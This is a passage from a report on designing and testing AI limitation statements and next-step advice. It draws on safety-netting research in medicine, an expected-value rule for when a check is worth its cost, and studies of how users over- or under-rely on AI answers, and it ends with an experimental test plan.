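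Patients also misremember whether they were given advice. After phone calls in which the GP had given safety-netting advice, 69.1% of patients correctly recalled receiving it. When the researchers had found no such advice in the call, 37.1% of patients still thought they had received some. Only four of the 96 calls involved written advice. AI systems have an advantage because their advice is usually in writing, although a user still has to find the conversation again two weeks later.

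Safety-netting has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Nicholson and colleagues found no evidence on whether it improves cancer detection, and Cox and colleagues note that recommendations for doing it well are rarely based on empirical research. So developers should treat it as a sensible checklist and test whether it works in their product.

### When a check is worth its cost

Users can't check everything, so a system should recommend a check only if it is likely to save more than it costs. As a simple rule, a check is worth making when:

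Chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss > cost of the check

In the invented supplement case, suppose a full pack costs $60 and the shop doesn't accept returns. There is a 30% chance that the supplement does nothing for the user. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that the ten articles would reveal this. Getting and reading them costs the user $3 in fees and time. On average, the check saves 0.3 × 0.5 × $60 = $9, which is more than it costs, so it is worth making. If the user is buying only a $6 trial pack, the same check saves $0.90 on average and isn't worth $3.

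A possible drug interaction changes the result because the potential loss is much larger. Suppose the chance of a dangerous interaction is 1%, a pharmacist would catch it 90% of the time, and the harm is equivalent to losing $10,000. Asking the pharmacist is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $90, far more than a few minutes of the user's time. The $10,000 is a crude figure for an injury, but asking would be worthwhile even if the true loss were $1,000.

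Systems can rarely estimate the chance of error precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. For the $60 pack, the check pays for itself if the chance of error is above $3 ÷ (0.5 × $60) = 10%, so an estimate of 30% could be quite inaccurate without changing the advice. For the trial pack, the same calculation gives 100%, so no estimate would justify the check.

The rule leaves out false alarms, in which the articles might put the user off a supplement that would have worked. Suppose the supplement has a 70% chance of working and, if it does work, the articles have a 10% chance of suggesting that it doesn't. If the user would then lose a benefit worth $20, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.7 × 0.1 × $20 = $1.40. That reduces the value of the check from $9 to $7.60, which is still more than $3. The user also has to check before buying, because afterwards the $60 has been spent.

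A system can use rough versions of these figures to choose which one or two checks to recommend. It needn't show users the arithmetic and can give the reason in words, such as "This is worth checking before you buy the full pack."

### U-Lens

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people decide which parts of a long AI answer to check and how to check them. It first picks out passages that may be uncertain, from a single date to a whole paragraph. It also looks for statements that seem to conflict with each other.

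A statistical model estimates the probability that the facts support each passage. Mei and colleagues trained this model on 7,059 passages labelled by an AI judge with web search. The priority score is 1 minus that probability, so a passage with a 20% chance of support scores 0.8 and appears near the top of the list. For statements that seem to conflict, the score is the system's confidence that they are in tension. Users can adjust the minimum score a passage needs to appear.

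Clicking on a passage in U-Lens opens a card that explains what might be wrong, suggests what to do about it and estimates how much effort that would take. The suggestions come from an earlier study in which 12 people read AI answers and explained what they would do about each doubt. They usually wanted to search the web for names and dates, but to ask the model about vague wording or unfamiliar terms. They often ignored a doubt if it was unimportant or hard to resolve. U-Lens can suggest a web search, a question to the same model, a comparison with another model, postponing judgement, or dropping the passage.

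In the main study, 18 participants prepared AI-written background material for an imaginary teammate. Each checked one answer with U-Lens and another with simple labels showing whether each sentence had low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same statistical model. Participants had five checks per answer.

| Average result | U-Lens | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
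| Checks spent on passages without an error | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens helped people find errors faster, but the study was too small to show whether they also judged the passages better. Mei and colleagues also avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. With more accurate answers, users would presumably find nothing wrong in more of the suggested checks.

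Participants took the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, often because they preferred a different tool. But 10 of the 18 participants said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or what to look for on a web page. For these users, a precise question may have been more useful than advice on which tool to use.

The list also drew attention away from what it left out. Discussing errors in unmarked sentences, one participant said "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and six worried that the approach fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention. A system that recommends checks should therefore make clear which parts of the answer it has not assessed.

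Another weakness of the ranking is that the score reflects only how likely a passage is to be wrong. A birthplace with a 60% chance of error would rank above a drug dose with a 10% chance, although a wrong dose could do far more harm. Multiplying the score by the likely loss, as in the calculation above, would put the dose first.

### Asking the user, checking the world or acting

A system can often resolve a doubt before it answers by looking something up or asking the user. It has to choose between the two, since asking takes the user's time and a lookup can't reveal what the user wants.

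*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks for a "later" flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can find the ticket number in the airline's records. The paper's method generates five interpretations of the request and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the right action is still unclear within each interpretation, the agent looks for more information.

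The method measures both kinds of doubt with entropy, which is 0 when the agent is sure of one action and rises as its probabilities spread over several:

- Doubt about the request = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy within each interpretation
- Doubt about the facts = average entropy within each interpretation

In an invented case, the word "later" in a request has two interpretations. If it means tonight, the agent is certain to search tonight's flights, and if it means tomorrow, the agent is certain to search tomorrow's. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), but the entropy within each interpretation is 0, so all the doubt concerns the request. In a second case, the agent hasn't read the fare rules, so under both interpretations it is evenly split between changing the ticket and refusing. The entropy is then 0.69 both overall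 and within each interpretation, so all the doubt concerns the facts. With the study's thresholds, the agent asks the user if doubt about the request exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it looks something up if doubt about the facts exceeds 0.20, and acts if neither does.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated retail and airline customer service. It raised the agent's average success rate from 17.40% to 28.17%, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method. Versions that could only ask the user or only look things up reached 25.15% and 22.85%. The agent used a small model and still failed most tasks. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%.

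In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in which a system asks a question only if the answer would change its recommendation. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and has not said whether price or location matters more. If the same flat is best either way, the system should recommend it without asking. If no flat meets the group's budget and commute limits, asking about preferences won't help, so the system should propose the smallest change to those limits that would let at least one flat qualify.

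GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 such puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in puzzles where it should simply have acted. Puzzles of that kind made up half the set, so it got about 14% of them wrong, compared with under 1% of those that required a question or a changed condition. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, in puzzles where it should have acted.

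A response could contain the right decision and still be unusable. With the original instructions, only 50.79% of GPT-6 Astra's responses were fully correct, meaning that the decision was right and the action, question or proposed change passed an automatic check. When the researchers spelled out what each response had to contain, the figure rose to 94.40% on a subset of the puzzles. The share of right decisions rose by only about two points, so much of the gain came from putting the required content in the expected place. When a system tells users what to do next, its developer could similarly require separate entries for the person or source to consult, the question to ask and the deadline.

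Models can also ask for clarification too rarely. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed important details from half of the tasks in two tests and had agents rate the clarity of the request separately from their confidence in the next action. In nine of ten combinations of model and test, these agents made better decisions about when to ask than agents that used a single confidence score. Even with separate ratings, GPT-5.1 asked for the missing details in only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra assessment may also have distracted the agents slightly, because average task success across all five of the study's tests was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method.

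The two kinds of error may depend on how obvious it is that information is missing. In the puzzles, a preference is plainly missing, which seems to lead models to ask about it. A request for "a shirt" looks complete, although the user may have a colour and size in mind. In both cases, the system can compare what it would do under each likely answer. For example, if it would recommend a small trial pack whether or not the user has insomnia, it doesn't need to ask about insomnia.

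### Does this shift the system's work onto users?

People use AI to save time, so an answer that ends with a list of checks can seem to hand the work back to them. The company avoids the expense of checking and can blame users for any error they miss. *What is safety-netting?* similarly criticises the poor doctor who makes no diagnostic decisions and "passes all his uncertainty" onto patients. U-Lens partly supports the objection. Of its 18 users, 17 said it made checking easier to organise, but some found the explanations long, and one spent extra time looking for problems U-Lens might have missed.

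Before telling users what to do next, a system should do every worthwhile check it can do itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues examined 19,022 steps at which customer-service agents faced uncertainty. In 89.1% of them, the agent could have obtained the missing information from records, rules, calculations or the earlier conversation. The other 10.9% depended on something only the user knew. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for information it could have looked up.

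Those agents had access to company databases that contained most of the answers, so the share would probably be lower for open questions about health or law. But the system can also check more cheaply than the user can. If a subscription let it read the ten supplement articles for 10 cents, the check would be worth making even for the $6 trial pack, where it saves $0.90 on average. It would not be worth $3 of the user's time.

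More checking doesn't always help, however. When Li, Zhang and colleagues limited how many times per task the agent could stop to assess its uncertainty, it did best with a limit of 16. Without a limit, it took about a quarter longer and succeeded slightly less often, though the drop in success could be due to chance.

Users will still have to do some things themselves, such as log in to a library, state a preference or talk to a pharmacist. The system can make these tasks easier by listing the articles to look up or drafting a question for the pharmacist. Participants in *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, a Swedish study, similarly felt that patients should not have to force their way back into the health system. Advice to see a specialist doesn't help much if the user can't get an appointment, so the system should also suggest an alternative, such as a pharmacist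 or a nurse-run phone line.

### Small first steps and advice to wait

If a doubt is hard to resolve, the user can often choose a step that is easy to undo. Buying the $6 trial pack instead of the $60 pack limits the financial loss to $6 and lets the user see whether the supplement seems to help. The pack should last more than a week, because one of the invented trials found no difference in the first week. Even then, the result would be only a rough guide, since sleep varies from night to night and people may sleep better because they expect to.

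A step can be reversible in one respect but not in another. A trial pack doesn't reduce the danger of a drug interaction, which might occur with the first tablet, so the user should speak to the pharmacist before trying even the small pack.

Waiting can also be a good next step, as long as the user knows what to wait for. Doctors use what they call the "test of time", letting an illness develop or clear up before they decide on further tests. Friedemann Smith and colleagues warn that this can harm patients if the doctor doesn't also give safety-netting advice. In one recording from *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, a GP gave a child's parent a prescription for antibiotics to start only if the child was no better after two or three days, so the parent knew how long to wait and already had what was needed for the next step.

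Advice to "wait for more research" doesn't tell the user how long to wait or what result to look for. If a user is considering an expensive treatment and a large trial is due to report in the spring, the system can give the expected date, explain which result would favour the treatment, and mention any harm that waiting could cause. It should not recommend waiting if the delay is dangerous.

Neighbour's three questions work well for the supplement too. If it helps, the user should start to fall asleep faster. If there is no clear change by the end of the trial pack, it probably isn't worth buying more. The invented answer could therefore end with this advice:

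> Since the trials disagree, I suggest starting with the $6 two-week pack. Before the first tablet, ask a pharmacist whether the supplement is safe with your blood pressure medicine. Write down roughly how long you take to fall asleep, starting a week before you try the supplement. If you see no clear improvement after two weeks, don't buy the $60 pack. If you develop swelling of the face or trouble breathing, stop taking the supplement and call emergency services immediately.

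## Testing whether users make better decisions

An accurate, well-placed limitation statement that ends with sensible advice may still not improve users' decisions. Users may skip it, or it may discourage them from relying on correct answers. To find out whether the statement helps, a developer has to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

### Why trust ratings are a poor test

Many studies ask users how much they trust a system because this is easy to do, but more trust is an improvement only if the system's answers are reliable. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI answers with the help of a full article, three passages from it or an AI-written explanation. The group with explanations caught the fewest errors but trusted the answering AI most, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 and 4.3 for the other groups.

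Ratings of an answer's quality have the same weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether each answer offered a good justification. Answers with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users notice false AI output. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still act on it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. In one experiment, people found an AI search tool more satisfying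 than a conventional one even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

People also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people gave their opinion of products before and after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. They consistently rated the reviews more helpful than the summary, although the summary sometimes changed their opinion more.

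### Overreliance, underreliance and what each costs

A better test records what users do with answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong. Three figures matter most:

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Correct final decisions = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers

The test should also record how many checks users make, whether those checks reveal the error, and how long each decision takes. Slightly better decisions may not be worth it if each one takes three times as long.

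In a hypothetical test, two similar groups of users see the same 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Only one group's answers include limitation statements.

| Invented result | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 65 + 6 = 71 | 56 + 18 = 74 |

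The statement prevented 12 wrong acceptances but caused 9 wrong rejections, so it greatly reduced overreliance but led to only 3 more correct decisions. Whether it helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer wastes $60 on a full pack of the invented supplement, and rejecting a right one loses a benefit worth $20. The statement then saves users 12 × $60 = $720 and costs them 9 × $20 = $180, a net gain of $540 over the 100 answers. If accepting a wrong answer wastes only $6 on a trial pack, the statement saves $72 but still costs $180, so users would be better off without it.

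Without the statement, users made 71 correct decisions, just one more than if they had accepted every answer unread. The statement should be judged by whether it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, and in this test it did. Users accepted 68 answers with the statement, down from 89 without it. If they had just become warier of every answer, right or wrong, they would have accepted about 50 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and made only about 61 correct decisions.

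The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5 answers in 100 were wrong and users accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, the statement would reduce correct decisions from 89 to 79. At these rates, it increases correct decisions only if more than about 24% of the answers are wrong. Researchers often make half the answers wrong so that they have enough errors to study. This favours anything that makes users more cautious. A product can avoid much of this drop by adding statements only to answers with a limit that matters.

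### Phrases that admit doubt

The simplest intervention is to add a few words of doubt to the AI's answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems").

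| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedges significantly increased the share of correct answers, and a further analysis suggests they did so by reducing overreliance. Still, people with the hedging AI did no better than people with no AI. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in correct answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring "I'm not sure" to "the evidence is uncertain".

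The hedges were also unrelated to whether an answer was right, so participants could not have used them to tell which answers to doubt. In the first-person group, people gave correct answers about as often when the AI had hedged (75.7%) as when it had not (73.6%). The phrases probably made them more careful in general, which helps when half the AI's answers are wrong. It would help less with a more accurate system. These participants were also less keen to use the AI again.

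General warnings seem to do even less. Blanchard and colleagues describe the effects of such warnings as the weakest and most mixed of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

### Explanations, links and passages

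In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight factual questions, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got them right. A fictional AI also answered each question and was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

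| What came with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of both the right and wrong answers, while links helped them tell right from wrong. People decided best with links alone in this study, but that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would decide correctly about 74% of the time with both explanations and links, and 69% with links alone.

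Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right answer 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% of the time when they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The links were also more reliable than those in many products, since all were real and relevant and led to mostly accurate pages.

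Irons and colleagues tested a task closer to checking a research report. Their 162 participants each judged 15 AI answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The table compares the groups given the full article, three passages a search program picked from it, or an AI explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
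|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overreliance (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Underreliance (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the two rows above them. Of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong, and with explanations people accepted 86.5. If *x* of the accepted answers were wrong, people accepted 86.5 − *x* right answers and rejected 30 − *x* wrong ones. These add up to the 80.8 correct judgements, so 116.5 − 2*x* = 80.8 and *x* is about 18, or 60% of the wrong answers.

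The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they judged answers correctly, but they made very different errors. People with explanations failed to spot most of the wrong answers, while people with passages rejected more of the right ones. For simple answers such as a location, the type of support did not significantly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people judged more accurately with the full article than with an explanation.

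The explanations were especially risky because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answers. A limitation statement instead gives users reasons for doubt.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such a statement. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that opened within the page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which could point out where the evidence conflicted. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

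Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 39.5% with the verdict explanation and 35.5% with neither. The uncertainty explanations listed fragments of text and described how each raised or lowered the AI's certainty, and some people understandably found them contradictory or hard to follow. A plain sentence about the conflict in the text might work better.

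Overreliance was much lower than in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the experiment can't show whether the documents were the reason, because every group had them. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, since nobody had to do the research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants who weren't given an explanation were the most likely to open everything (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups), so people seem to check less when they have an explanation.

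### Displayed agreement and disagreement

Users who are shown that sources disagree may not act on the disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI gave each participant an overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the technical details. These two verdicts agreed for half of the cars, and the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not they agreed.

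| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed, separate verdicts agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong verdicts followed, separate verdicts agree | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Right verdicts followed, separate verdicts disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong verdicts followed, separate verdicts disagree | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Participants followed the AI more often when they could see that the separate verdicts agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change their behavior. Agreement was weak evidence that the verdicts were correct, because one model had produced both.

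Ignoring the disagreement did no harm in this experiment because the disagreement did not predict errors, though it might in a real product. Participants got no feedback, so they could not have learned whether it did. They also had to work out for themselves why the verdicts differed and what to do about it. Where there were explanations, each one supported its own verdict. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing explanations of the disagreement itself.

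The study also shows that the share of correct decisions can be misleading unless the two kinds of error are measured separately. Participants who saw only the overall verdict made correct decisions 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations. But the second group followed 65% of the wrong verdicts, while the first followed 56%. The second group did better only because it followed the AI more often and the AI was mostly right. Participants who followed every verdict would have been correct 75% of the time.

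Users do notice some contradictions. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They could resolve the Brazil contradiction using the figures in the answer, whereas the car buyers had only two opposing verdicts. That may explain why the two groups responded differently, although the contradictions arose by accident and there were only three. This suggests that a limitation statement should include the fact that lets the user judge the conflict.

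### What people do outside the laboratory

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked the chatbot for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

That share is hard to compare with clicks. The records omit people who read an answer and left, links that users opened, and searches they made elsewhere. The people in these collections had also made their conversations public or agreed to share them for research. Someone who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also checking the answer with the system that produced it.

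Many users had nothing else to check the answers against. The answers used language that appealed to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of these exchanges, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit suggests that about a third of the apparent appeals to authority were false matches, and the exported records may have lost some links, but the gap would still be large after allowing for both. A test should therefore count sources that users can open, not phrases such as "studies show".

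Users responded only slightly differently when an answer expressed doubt. Their odds of checking the answer rather than accepting it were about 10% higher, and their odds of disputing it rather than accepting it were about 4% higher. These are associations, so the subject of the conversation could explain part of them.

The doubts were also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in over 70% of those replies. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing tasks (5.2%). An average of one check per user could therefore come from a few people who check everything and many who check nothing.

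A friendly tone may make a warning less effective. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people tried out what they believed was a new health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

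The researchers also compared a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, a button that users had to press before continuing, and no tool at all. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of the people given the optional button pressed it. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, but the result still favours putting a check close to the limitation statement. The experiment can't show whether the buttons would make people reject good answers, because all the information was false and any loss of trust counted as an improvement.

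### Why the results differ

How often people check sources depends heavily on how easy it is and what they are there to do. Users clicked on a source in 1% of visits in the Pew study of Google's AI summaries, and in about 26% of cases in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. In *Show me the evidence*, where the documents were on the same page and judging claims was the whole task, most people opened everything. People also check more when a researcher is present. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work and asked them to think aloud, the rate of clicking rose to 63.8%.

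The same difference may explain the mixed results for explanations. Explanations increased overreliance in Irons and colleagues' study, where they replaced the article, but made no clear difference in *Show me the evidence*, where users could open the documents with one click. Explanations probably do more harm when users have nothing else to consult.

Participants in these experiments received a fixed payment, so accepting a wrong answer did not reduce their pay. Real stakes could lead people to check answers more or less carefully. Someone about to take a new medicine might check more carefully than the participants did, while someone settling an argument with a friend might not check at all.

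Users' reports of what they did can also differ from their recorded behaviour. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but clicks were recorded for only 31% to 35%. Some participants may have counted reading a link's title as using the source, but a survey alone would still have suggested about twice as much checking as took place.

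None of the experiments can show what happens when people see limitation statements every day. Those that tested several answers gave each person 8 to 16 answers in a single session. People may stop noticing a warning after a few weeks, even if it works at first.

### A test plan

Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them in context with their actual users. For the invented supplement assistant, the developer could assign users at random to these groups:

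| Group | What users see | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Their usual search tools | Whether the assistant helps at all |
| Plain answer | The answer alone | How users behave without a warning |
| Blanket disclaimer | The answer with "AI can make mistakes" | Whether a specific statement does better |
| Limitation statement | The answer with its own statement | The effect of the proposed design |
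| Misplaced statement | Similar statements on randomly chosen answers | Whether users have only become warier in general |

The last group matters because random expressions of doubt improved results in the hedging experiment. If misplaced statements improve decisions as much as accurate ones, users are not responding to their content. The developer should explain the deception to this group afterwards.

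The developer also needs answers already known to be right or wrong. Questions that recent systematic reviews have answered are a good source, provided that the assistant can't find the reviews. The assistant's own mistakes make better test material than invented ones, which may be too easy or too hard to spot. Some wrong answers should carry no statement about their limits, because users may take a missing warning as a sign that an answer is reliable, as U-Lens users did with unmarked sentences. If errors are more common in the test than in ordinary use, the developer should recalculate the results for the ordinary error rate.

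Participants should make a decision, such as whether to buy the full pack, buy the trial pack, check first or buy nothing. Their bonus should depend on the outcome so that they have a reason to care, and checking should use up time or part of the bonus, because checking takes time or money in real life. The software should record what participants decide, which documents they open and how long they take. Questions about trust should come at the end. Before the test begins, the developer should write down how much harm each kind of error would do and what result would justify releasing the feature.

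The number of participants needed depends on the measure. About 20 judgements of wrong answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the invented fall in overreliance from 80% to 40%. The same chance of detecting the rise in correct decisions from 71% to 74% would require about 3,500 judgements per group, and more if each person gave several, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The invented test of 100 answers was far too small to establish that rise.

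A test for habituation should follow the same people as they use the assistant for several weeks. Suppose overreliance with the statement is 40% in the first week and 70% in the fourth, while it stays at 80% with plain answers. The statement's benefit has then shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10. Shorter reading times and fewer opened documents would be early signs of habituation. The developer could also test whether rarer statements stay effective for longer, for example by showing them on one answer in ten to some users and on half the answers to others.

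Results for people who know little about the subject should be analyzed separately. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, car buyers who knew more about cars were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. A short quiz before the test would separate the two groups more reliably than asking people to rate themselves. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of each, overreliance might fall from 70% to 10% among knowledgeable users but only from 90% to 70% among beginners. The average would fall from 80% to 40%, but most beginners would still accept wrong answers. The developer could then write a plainer statement with an easier check and test it on beginners alone.
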